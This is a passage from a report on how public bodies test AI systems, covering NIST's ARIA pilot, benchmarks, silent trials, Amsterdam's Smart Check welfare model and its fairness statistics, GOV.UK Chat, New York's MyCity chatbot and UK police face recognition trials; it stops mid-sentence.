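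Part of the difference comes from how NIST built the scores. Model testing has no users, so its score comes only from annotators, while the field score also includes users' ratings. Users rated the TV application worse (5.00) than annotators did (3.58). Annotators also answered extra questions about the field dialogues. A fairer comparison averages only the five items they rated in both model testing and the field. On those items, the meal planner still improves a lot in the field, from 6.30 to 2.84, but the TV application worsens only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of the TV application's apparent decline therefore comes from differences in what the testers measured.

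The meal planner's fixed prompts may explain its poor laboratory score. In them, the user asks for Fourth of July hamburgers, then mentions a nut allergy and coeliac disease, requests meat "the more raw, the better" and complains about missing cheese. Field testers used their own dietary needs, which were probably less demanding.

NIST warns against comparing scores between applications because each application does a different task. The meal planner had a field score of 2.80 and the TV application had 4.29, but this does not mean the meal planner is safer, and a hidden allergen is a much more serious failure than a revealed ending.

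The pilot was also very small, with 508 dialogues, or about 24 per application at each level if spread evenly. NIST published example scores for only three pairs of application and task, without margins of error, and lists measuring uncertainty as future work. In the uncalibrated data, annotators could not determine whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of 741 judgements. ARIA 0.1 is therefore good evidence that the kind of test can change the result, but very weak evidence of how large the change usually is. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of the same type.

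### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful. They are cheap, and an agency can run thousands of questions without exposing anyone to a wrong answer. If the vendor updates its model, the agency can run the same questions again to see what changed. It can also compare products, which is difficult in a field test where each product has different users. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue at length for studying AI in use but still call benchmark-style evaluation "invaluable during model development".

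Benchmarks are probably most useful for ruling systems out. A very low score on relevant questions is usually enough to reject a system, because a model that gets the rules wrong in a test is unlikely to get them right when the question comes from a confused applicant. A high score still leaves open how the system will perform with the base rates, users and staff of a real service.

Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot test of 30 questions about SNAP, on topics such as income limits, work requirements and immigration status, with answers taken from federal regulations and official guidance. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small and now dated model, averaged around 40% when it answered from memory. With only 30 questions, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the test couldn't distinguish between two models of similar quality. But it was enough to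 show that an agency should not let this model answer applicants without giving it the policy documents.

The pattern of mistakes was more informative than the average score. The models Ponak tested did well on basic income thresholds but struggled with a 2025 law that rewrote the work requirements and with differences between federal and state rules. An agency can respond by giving the model its state's current rules and running the questions again.

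### Bringing the test closer to the service

Question sets about a particular service test knowledge of benefit rules directly, instead of using general ability as a stand-in. If the questions are worded the way people really write, they also reduce the mismatch in phrasing between the test and real use. They do not test how staff use the answers, and they match the service's mix of cases only if someone draws the questions from its own records. They also need upkeep. Majithia and colleagues, who had three people check a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs, warn that their dataset will go out of date as policies change. A model with current knowledge would then lose marks for correct answers to questions affected by those changes.

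Scores on published test sets can also be too high because the model saw the questions during training, a problem called data contamination. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, deals with this by keeping the test data secret. Data owners submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. According to NIST (2026), the programme started with three tests and results from a single model.

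Keeping test data secret prevents contamination, but the test can still have the wrong base rate or population. A benefits agency could largely fix both problems by submitting a random sample of its own files. No agency has a ready-made way to do this for benefits yet, because NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first tasks. Even a test on an agency's own files would provide no information about users or caseworkers.

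Context specification, the method that Holmes and colleagues propose, starts before anyone chooses a test. The evaluators interview the people who will use, manage or be affected by the system, and map how the work is really done. They then turn vague worries into things they can observe. At the imaginary rail operator, a manager wonders whether staff are relying on the tool too much. The evaluators name this over-reliance and note that it might arise because recruiters under time pressure accept the top-ranked names. Next, they list the evidence they need: how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, and whether the software records overrides at all.

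The result is a document called a context brief, which also sorts the questions by where testers can answer them. Testers can check on a computer whether the ranking is stable or favours certain applicants, but they have to watch recruiters at work to measure over-reliance on it.

Context specification deals more directly with stand-in labels than with the other causes above, because the agency must decide what it cares about before it picks a measure. It also helps the agency notice that it has to test for the effects of phrasing and staff behaviour, though it does not remove them. The evidence for the method is thin, as the rail operator is an invented example. Holmes and colleagues also acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills and up-to-date documents that the method requires.

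NIST is moving in a similar direction. In August 2026 it published a draft framework called the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

### When the model works and the institution isn't ready

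A system can pass every test of the model and still fail to reach the public. Legara and colleagues, who include researchers at the Philippine Department of Education, describe two projects in a large national school system that were technically promising but had not got past a limited pilot when they wrote. One is the photograph tool, and the other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they may fall behind.

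The obstacles lay in the schools and the ministry. For the reading tool, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. Without a referral route, even a perfectly accurate tool would identify children whom nobody had been assigned to help.

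Legara and colleagues turn this experience into five conditions that an institution should check for each system:

- Approvals, training and timetables fit the way the frontline works.
- The institution can lawfully and practically obtain data that represents the people it serves.
- Qualified staff are available to review outputs and have the authority to override them.
- There is money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot.
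- Someone has settled the legal questions about consent, privacy and appeals.

The agency uses the answers to decide whether to hold off on using the system, validate it internally, run a limited pilot or roll it out more broadly. The framework deliberately has no total score, because a large maintenance budget can't make up for unlawful data sharing. It rests on only two cases, both from one school system and described by people close to them, so it is better treated as a checklist than as a tested predictor of success. But it covers something no benchmark can measure, and an agency can go through it while the model is still in the laboratory.

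## How silent trials and live pilots work, with Amsterdam's welfare model as the example

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it silently, changed it, piloted it on live applications in 2023 and then dropped it. Outsiders can follow most of this because the city ran journalists' analyses on its own data and released the totals. Such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use.

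### Planning a trial

Even in health care, where there is a body of research on silent trials, testers have no formal guidance for running them, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. They have to write their own plan, and they need to finish it before the first results show which choices would make the system look better.

A test starts with the system's purpose, which determines what to count. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, argue that a system has failed if it catches more fraud but cuts off eligible people. A benefits office that agrees would count both the errors it finds and the applicants it investigates without finding any.

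Nobody acts on the model's flags in a silent trial, so the trial can't measure some of the results the office may want, such as fewer people falling into debt through overpayments. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, suggests measuring a more immediate outcome that is correlated with the one that matters. Here that could be the number of overpayments the model would have caught before the first payment.

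Next, testers choose the cases. They usually do best to include every case that arrives in a fixed period, so that nobody can leave out the awkward ones. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, did this with a model that predicts how long a child will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial on all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services over six months in 2024. The model made its prediction when each child arrived, clinicians never saw it, and the researchers reported the results month by month.

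A child's length of stay is easy to verify, but many outcomes depend on someone's judgement. In *The silent trial*, which tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds, the researchers counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that surgery also depends on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. A welfare office has the same problem if it treats a caseworker's decision to send a file for investigation as proof that the file contained an error.

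The people who establish the ground truth should also not know what the model predicted, because an investigator who sees a high score may look harder and find more. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking AI-assigned labels, similarly warns that a checker who can see the pay in a job advertisement may be inclined to label well-paid jobs as remote. The simple fix is to mix flagged and unflagged files and remove the scores.

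Testers also need a comparison group, because a false positive rate of 15% might be terrible or a big improvement, depending on how often staff wrongly flag people now. In a silent trial this comparison takes little extra work, since staff are still deciding the same cases in the usual way. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* lists it among the main benefits of silent trials. In a live pilot the testers have to set up the comparison themselves, for example by sending some applications to the old process at random, much as cancer-screening trials assign patients.

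A live pilot also needs a stopping rule. Suppose the benefits office expects its model to wrongly flag 10% of correct applications. It could agree to stop if the model wrongly flags 30 or more of the first 200 correct applications. If the true rate is 10%, there is less than a 2% chance of stopping by bad luck. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of stopping is about 97%. The office should also fix the number of checks in advance, because a team that tests for a difference at the usual 5% level five times as the data accumulate has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

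Finally, the testers state in the plan which results would lead to launch, adjustment, another silent trial or the end of the project. An NHS project ran a chest X-ray system silently and used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. That is a sensible use of a silent trial, but after a major adjustment the testers need new cases, because a model tends to look good on the cases its developers used to correct it.

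### The cases nobody checks

If the benefits office investigates only the 135 applications that its model flagged, it won't find the 10 errors among the rest, and recall will appear to be 100% when it is 80%. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states it compactly. Let *Y*\* be the truth about a case (1 for an error, 0 for none) and let *Z* be 1 if somebody checked the case and 0 if nobody did. The database then holds

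*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

An unchecked case therefore gets a 0 whether or not it contains an error. The office could correct for this with statistics if it knew everything that influenced which cases staff checked. Often it doesn't, because a caseworker may have noticed something that nobody recorded, such as a nervous answer at the counter.

The problem gets worse when developers train the next model on the same records. Suppose staff have always investigated market traders and rarely landlords. The records contain many errors by traders, so the new model flags traders, and staff find more errors among them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can form a false picture of fraud in this way.

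The main remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too. Say the office checks 200 of one month's 865 unflagged applications and finds errors in 2. The best estimate is that about 9 of the 865 contain errors, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 31, so recall could be between 56% and 98%. After a year at that rate, the office would have checked 2,400 unflagged applications and found perhaps 28 errors, which would narrow the range for recall to about 74% to 86%.

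Another method is to choose every case partly at random. Suppose ten insurance claims arrive and an office can investigate only one. The model gives one claim a 30% chance of fraud and the other nine 5% each. The usual practice is to always investigate the 30% claim. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* proposes choosing in proportion to the predictions, so the top claim has a 30/75 = 40% chance of being picked and each of the others has a 1 in 15 chance. Claims that look riskier are still more likely to be checked, but every type of claim is checked eventually. Because the office knows the odds, it can also correct its estimates by counting each 5% claim it investigates as fifteen claims.

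The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random checks alongside a live model that looks for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments of a benefit called Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that, based on staff decisions on a random control sample, the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as untargeted checks. A member of staff decides every high-risk case, according to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025).

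Outperforming a random sample is fairly easy, though. If 5% of requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good as random selection would still find fraud in only 15% of the requests it flagged. The comparison also doesn't show whether experienced staff would choose better than the model.

Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects. An office can reduce that burden by reviewing the file first and contacting the applicant only if something is wrong.

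### How many cases a fair comparison needs

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its model wrongly flags one group more often than another. The actual false positive rates are 10% for group A and 14% for group B. How many cases would the office need to detect the difference?

Two conventions define the question. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means having an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For both to hold, the true difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical random error in the measured difference. With *n* cases in each group, that gives

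0.14 − 0.10 = 2.8 × √((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / *n*)

Solving for *n*:

*n* = 2.8² × (0.0900 + 0.1204) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

All 1,030 cases per group must be unproblematic, because a false positive rate ignores applications that contain errors. If 95% of applications are correct and group B makes up a fifth of applicants, the office needs about 5,400 applications to get enough unproblematic cases from group B. At 1,000 applications a month, that takes more than five months. Smaller differences require many more cases to detect. Telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800 unproblematic cases per group.

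A small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the model is fair, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. If the office wants evidence of fairness, it should first say how large a difference it would tolerate. Suppose the limit is 4 percentage points and both groups have a true rate of 10%. The office then needs about 1,200 unproblematic cases per group to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference falls within the limit.

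### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the file to the city's enforcement department. Investigators there may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, which may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check, the city's model, was supposed to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a higher share of its investigations.

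The Dutch newspaper Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the model's aim as keeping people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and published an analysis. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid features, such as postcodes, that can stand in for them. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see which features had raised a score. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

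A flag alone did not stop anyone's benefit. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one enforcement employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and someone in another department made the decision.

The weak point was the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The data therefore covered people whom staff already found suspicious and almost none of those they hadn't flagged. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

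### The silent test

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was considerably better than replaying old files, because the experts determined afresh whether each flag was correct. But they reinvestigated only flagged applications, so the test was weak at finding cases the model had missed.

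The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without that comparison, the city might have assumed that the model had copied its staff.

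### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
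| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model counts as fair on a measure if its value is the same for both groups. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. An official who wanted to defend the model could have cited only this result without saying anything false.

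Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to know which of the people it flagged didn't need investigating. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also have to know which of the people it didn't flag didn't need investigating.

Two equations connect the four measures:

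false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

false positive share = false positive rate × share not worth investigating

For non-Dutch applicants, the first gives 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. The second gives the base rates, which are not in the table. Dividing 17.68% by 43.88% shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so 60% were. Among Dutch applicants, 47% were worth investigating. Both figures are far above 7%, so the table probably describes a selected set of cases rather than the usual flow of applications.

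The second equation also shows why the measures conflict. Suppose the city had met its goal, with a false positive share of exactly 15% in both groups. The false positive rate would then be 15/0.40, or about 37%, for non-Dutch applicants and 15/0.53, or about 28%, for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. As long as the base rates differ, the city can equalise both measures only by wrongly flagging nobody.

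The false discovery rate conflicts with the false positive rate in a similar way. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with errors in 100 applications from the first and 200 from the second. If a model has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate in both groups, about 53% of the applications it flags in the first group will have no errors, compared with about 33% in the second.

- In the first group it makes 80 right flags and 90 wrong ones, so 53% of its flags are wrong.
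- In the second it makes 160 right flags and 80 wrong ones, so 33% are wrong.

Flags would be equally reliable in both groups at the same recall if the model wrongly flagged 180 people in the second group. But that would raise its false positive rate there from 10% to 22.5%.

A more accurate model can narrow several bias gaps at once, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The equations rule out closing all the gaps when base rates differ and the model still makes mistakes.

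The base rates themselves come from the labels. If investigators were quicker to call a non-Dutch person's file suspicious, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is due to their bias. No fairness measure calculated from those labels would reveal that bias.

### Reweighting the data

The team tried to repair the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse.

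Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 cases worth investigating. Similar weights give both groups 50 cases not worth investigating. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so features that only hint at nationality help the model predict the label much less.

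This worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But the difference in false discovery rates grew substantially. Parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too, which the city hadn't checked for.

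Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned about this kind of side effect. Equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, for example, or of migrant women in a particular district. These subgroups are also smaller, so it takes longer to collect enough cases to check whether they are treated equally.

### The live pilot

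In the live pilot, the model screened every incoming application, nearly 1,600 in all, and its flags now had consequences. Lighthouse dates the pilot from June to August 2023, but openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform that includes the city's work, says it began in April.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the main purpose had been to reduce them. The chance that an investigation found something barely changed.

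The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because "fewer" could refer to the share of flags that were wrong rather than the number. For example, if flags rose from 100 to 150 and wrong flags from 55 to 80, the share of wrong flags would fall from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people would face a needless investigation. Lighthouse's version deserves more weight because it had the underlying totals broken down by group, but it also relied on the city's calculations. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results.

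The pilot's biggest flaw was the lack of an independent comparison. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center's article says that a human reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register entry suggests that both could be true, since enforcement staff checked each flag and other staff could still refer an application that the model had not flagged. But these staff already knew what the model had decided, so their reviews were not an independent comparison.

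The pilot therefore couldn't show whether caseworkers would have treated women any better that summer, though their earlier record suggests they might not have. It also couldn't show whether investigations rose because of the model or because more of the applications had problems. Staff had no systematic reason to look at applications the model had passed, so the count of missed errors was probably too low.

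The city would have done better to have caseworkers screen all 1,600 applications without seeing the scores. It could then have compared the model's flags with the caseworkers' on the same people, though this would have taken some extra staff time. Sending a random tenth of applications to the old process would not have helped much, because at a 7% rate the caseworkers would have flagged only about 11 of those 160.

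### Why the bias reversed

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. If scores were accurate for the training data, where about half the cases were positive, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, correcting for the base rate multiplies those odds by 7/93, which leaves about 0.1 to 1. An application that only just crossed the threshold therefore had roughly a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The threshold would have had to be about 0.93 for an even chance. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but the threshold was too far off for that to matter much.

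A low threshold explains the extra investigations well, but it doesn't easily explain why the bias changed direction. If the city used the same threshold in the earlier tests, something else must have changed between those tests and the pilot.

The difference between men and women may well be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a 22% relative difference. Detecting that reliably would take about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many as the pilot had. But if the model wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, about 800 of each would be enough. We therefore can't tell from the 22% figure alone whether the difference was real. The city also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance.

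The applicants may have changed as well. The silent test covered 11 months of 2021 and 2022, while the pilot covered one summer more than a year later. Another Amsterdam project shows how much the choice of period can matter. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, a measure of the gap between groups' false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when the team mixed old and new cases before dividing them into training and test sets.

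The reweighting might also have overcorrected. It corrected for a link between nationality and labels among people whom staff had chosen to investigate, and that link could be weaker among ordinary applicants. This might explain the reversal for nationality, but it is a poor explanation for the reversal between men and women because the team did not reweight by gender.

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. This may be a coincidence. It may also be that something about the applications, or about how enforcement staff judged them, made flags against these groups look mistaken, whether the model or a caseworker raised them.

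A useful next step would be to run the original model on the pilot's applications. If it also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the cause would be the applicants or the labels. If it didn't, the reweighting would probably be the cause. Lighthouse, which obtained results for both versions of the model, still calls the decline in performance difficult to attribute. The most likely explanation is that the low threshold caused most of the extra investigations, and chance and a change in the applicants both contributed to the reversal.

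### Did the testing succeed?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The council agreed with him the following April.

One view is that Amsterdam's pilot worked as testing should. The city looked for bias, found it, published an unusual amount about it and ended the pilot before the system became permanent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city had set out to see whether the model would work, without assuming that it must. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, which is little compared with the cost of a benefits scandal. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that any solution will require trial and error and that "you have to pay that cost".

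Welfare applicants bore part of the burden, and their representatives had objected from the start. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, told the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The team removed age from the model in response to the council's criticism but continued the project. De Zwart doubted that a city should use past behaviour to judge what people will do next, however well the model performs.

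The critics have the better case on the narrower question of whether the pilot's failure was foreseeable. The city could have predicted the excess of flags, because it knew that over half of its training cases were positive and that staff normally flagged about 7%. The reversal of the bias was much harder to predict. But a silent trial can measure everything that went wrong in the pilot: the number of flags, how often they were right, and how wrong flags fell on different groups. Neither Lighthouse nor the Pulitzer Center describes a second silent trial of the reweighted model on new applications. Running one for a few months in early 2023 would probably have revealed the excess of flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, without putting anyone under investigation.

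The city had also not decided how much evidence of fairness would be enough. In October 2023, after the pilot, its executive accepted a recommendation from the local audit office to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) promised proposals for the first half of 2024. The reply concerns the city's algorithms in general, but the lack of a standard mattered for Smart Check, which Groot Wassink ended because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No trial can provide certainty, so a model held to that standard would fail however well it performed. If the city had agreed on a limit in advance, such as the 4 percentage points in the earlier example, the pilot could have produced a clear pass, a clear fail or a finding that more cases were needed.

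The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped using the model, because screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the difficult part of the decision to stop the model. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

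## Field tests of chatbots, face recognition and cancer screening

Amsterdam's pilot had no independent comparison and no agreed pass mark. Public bodies have field-tested three other kinds of AI system, using a different test design for each. The UK government let members of the public try a chatbot, a national laboratory sent volunteers past police face recognition cameras, and Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI. Of these, only the Swedish trial had both an independent comparison and a pass mark for the most important outcome.

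### GOV.UK Chat and what users can judge

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services. The Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes it as a retrieval-augmented system, in which software finds relevant official guidance and a language model then writes an answer from it. GDS, which runs the GOV.UK website, wanted to know whether people would find the chatbot useful and whether its answers were accurate enough for an official site.

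The Government Digital Service (GDS) first tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, on hundreds of invited users in late 2023. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that most of them liked it but that its answers were not accurate enough. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK phone app.

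| | Late 2023 test | Results published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who found it useful | Nearly 70% | 73% |
| Users who were satisfied | Just under 65% | 64% |
| Accuracy of answers | Below the GOV.UK standard | 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark |

Accuracy rose a lot, but satisfaction hardly changed. A likely reason is that people who ask about a tax deadline don't know the right answer, so they judge the reply on whether it is clear, relevant and quick. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster ones.

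The survey was also very small. GDS analysed 45 responses from the app pilot, about 7% of its users, so each percentage has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The survey could have missed a ten-point rise or fall in satisfaction.

The 90% accuracy figure comes from subject experts and automated grading tools. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that covers half of the question fails. This is much stricter than scoring each statement separately. But the chatbot answers only 88% of the questions within its scope, and GDS doesn't specify whether the 90% covers only those it answered. If it does, about 79% of the questions within its scope (0.88 × 0.90) got an accurate answer.

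The web pilot also showed that people phrased some questions in ways that the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer at all. Tests using neatly worded questions could easily have missed this problem. GDS then let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the user's question was ambiguous.

Users also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and its safeguards blocked all of them. When no failures occur in *n* tries, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, which here is 0.6%. This estimate applies only to attempts like those in the pilots, and a determined attacker may be more skilled than a curious member of the public.

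The pilots' main weakness was the lack of a comparison group. Users told GDS that the chatbot saved them time, and 99 people completed timed tasks with it, but GDS published no times for similar people using the ordinary website. GDS also built the chatbot it was evaluating. The app testers needed an iPhone and had to be willing to try unfinished software, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average person looking for help with benefits.

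GDS compared the chatbot with widely used consumer AI assistants and found that it scored higher on government questions. The comparison is useful because many people would otherwise ask one of those assistants. GDS released the chatbot to users of the app in May 2026, after what *GOV.UK Chat launches* (GDS, 2026) calls "a period of careful testing". The design lets GDS replace the language model as better ones appear, and each replacement will need a new accuracy score.

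### MyCity and the missing legal check

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the technology office gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 pre-launch test, without enough detail to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes a recording in which a co-founder of the vendor praised the city's attitude as "How do we get to yes?"

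Reporters did the missing check in early 2024 by asking the chatbot about rules they could look up. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a city law forbids. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it also failed to give the correct minimum wage. A city lawyer could probably have found the same errors in an afternoon before launch. Offenhartz's *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024) reported at the time that the city had left the chatbot online. The city later added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice.

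The audit found that the chatbot's answers were still unreliable in 2025. It could not answer when an auditor typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed answer when the auditor moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. Auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording might particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

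The city and its auditors also disagreed about how much of the user feedback was negative. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, which is 50 out of 70. The technology office claimed about 2.25%, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200. Neither figure measures how accurate the answers were. The auditors' figure may be too high because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, but the office's figure treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

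The technology office also claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 using all the questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. These figures aren't comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because GDS counted incomplete answers as failures, while New York's calculation left out answers that the office had classed as having "room for improvement".

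In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, after more than two years in beta, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the city government was nevertheless becoming more receptive to AI by July.

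### Volunteers in a crowd

A live face recognition system compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. A retrospective system searches a database for the face in an existing picture, such as a security camera still, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) explains. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they also wanted to know how well it worked in police operations.

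An ordinary police deployment can't answer that question. If the camera raises no alerts for an hour, officers can't tell whether anyone on the watchlist walked past. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, got around this by adding people whose identity it knew. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes the method:

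1. In July and August 2022 about 400 volunteers, mostly from agencies for film extras, joined the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff.
2. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times. Staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each pass, so NPL knew who had passed and when.
3. The volunteers were not on the police's own watchlist, so they didn't set off alerts during the operation. NPL saved the video and ran it through the software later.
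4. In one run, the watchlist included the volunteers' photographs. Any pass without a correct alert counted as a miss, which gave the recall.
5. In another run, the watchlist held only about 178,000 police photographs of other people. Any alert on a volunteer was therefore false, which gave the false positive rate.

NPL ignored alerts on other passers-by because it had no ground truth for them. The roughly 4,000 passes gave these results with the initial London camera settings:

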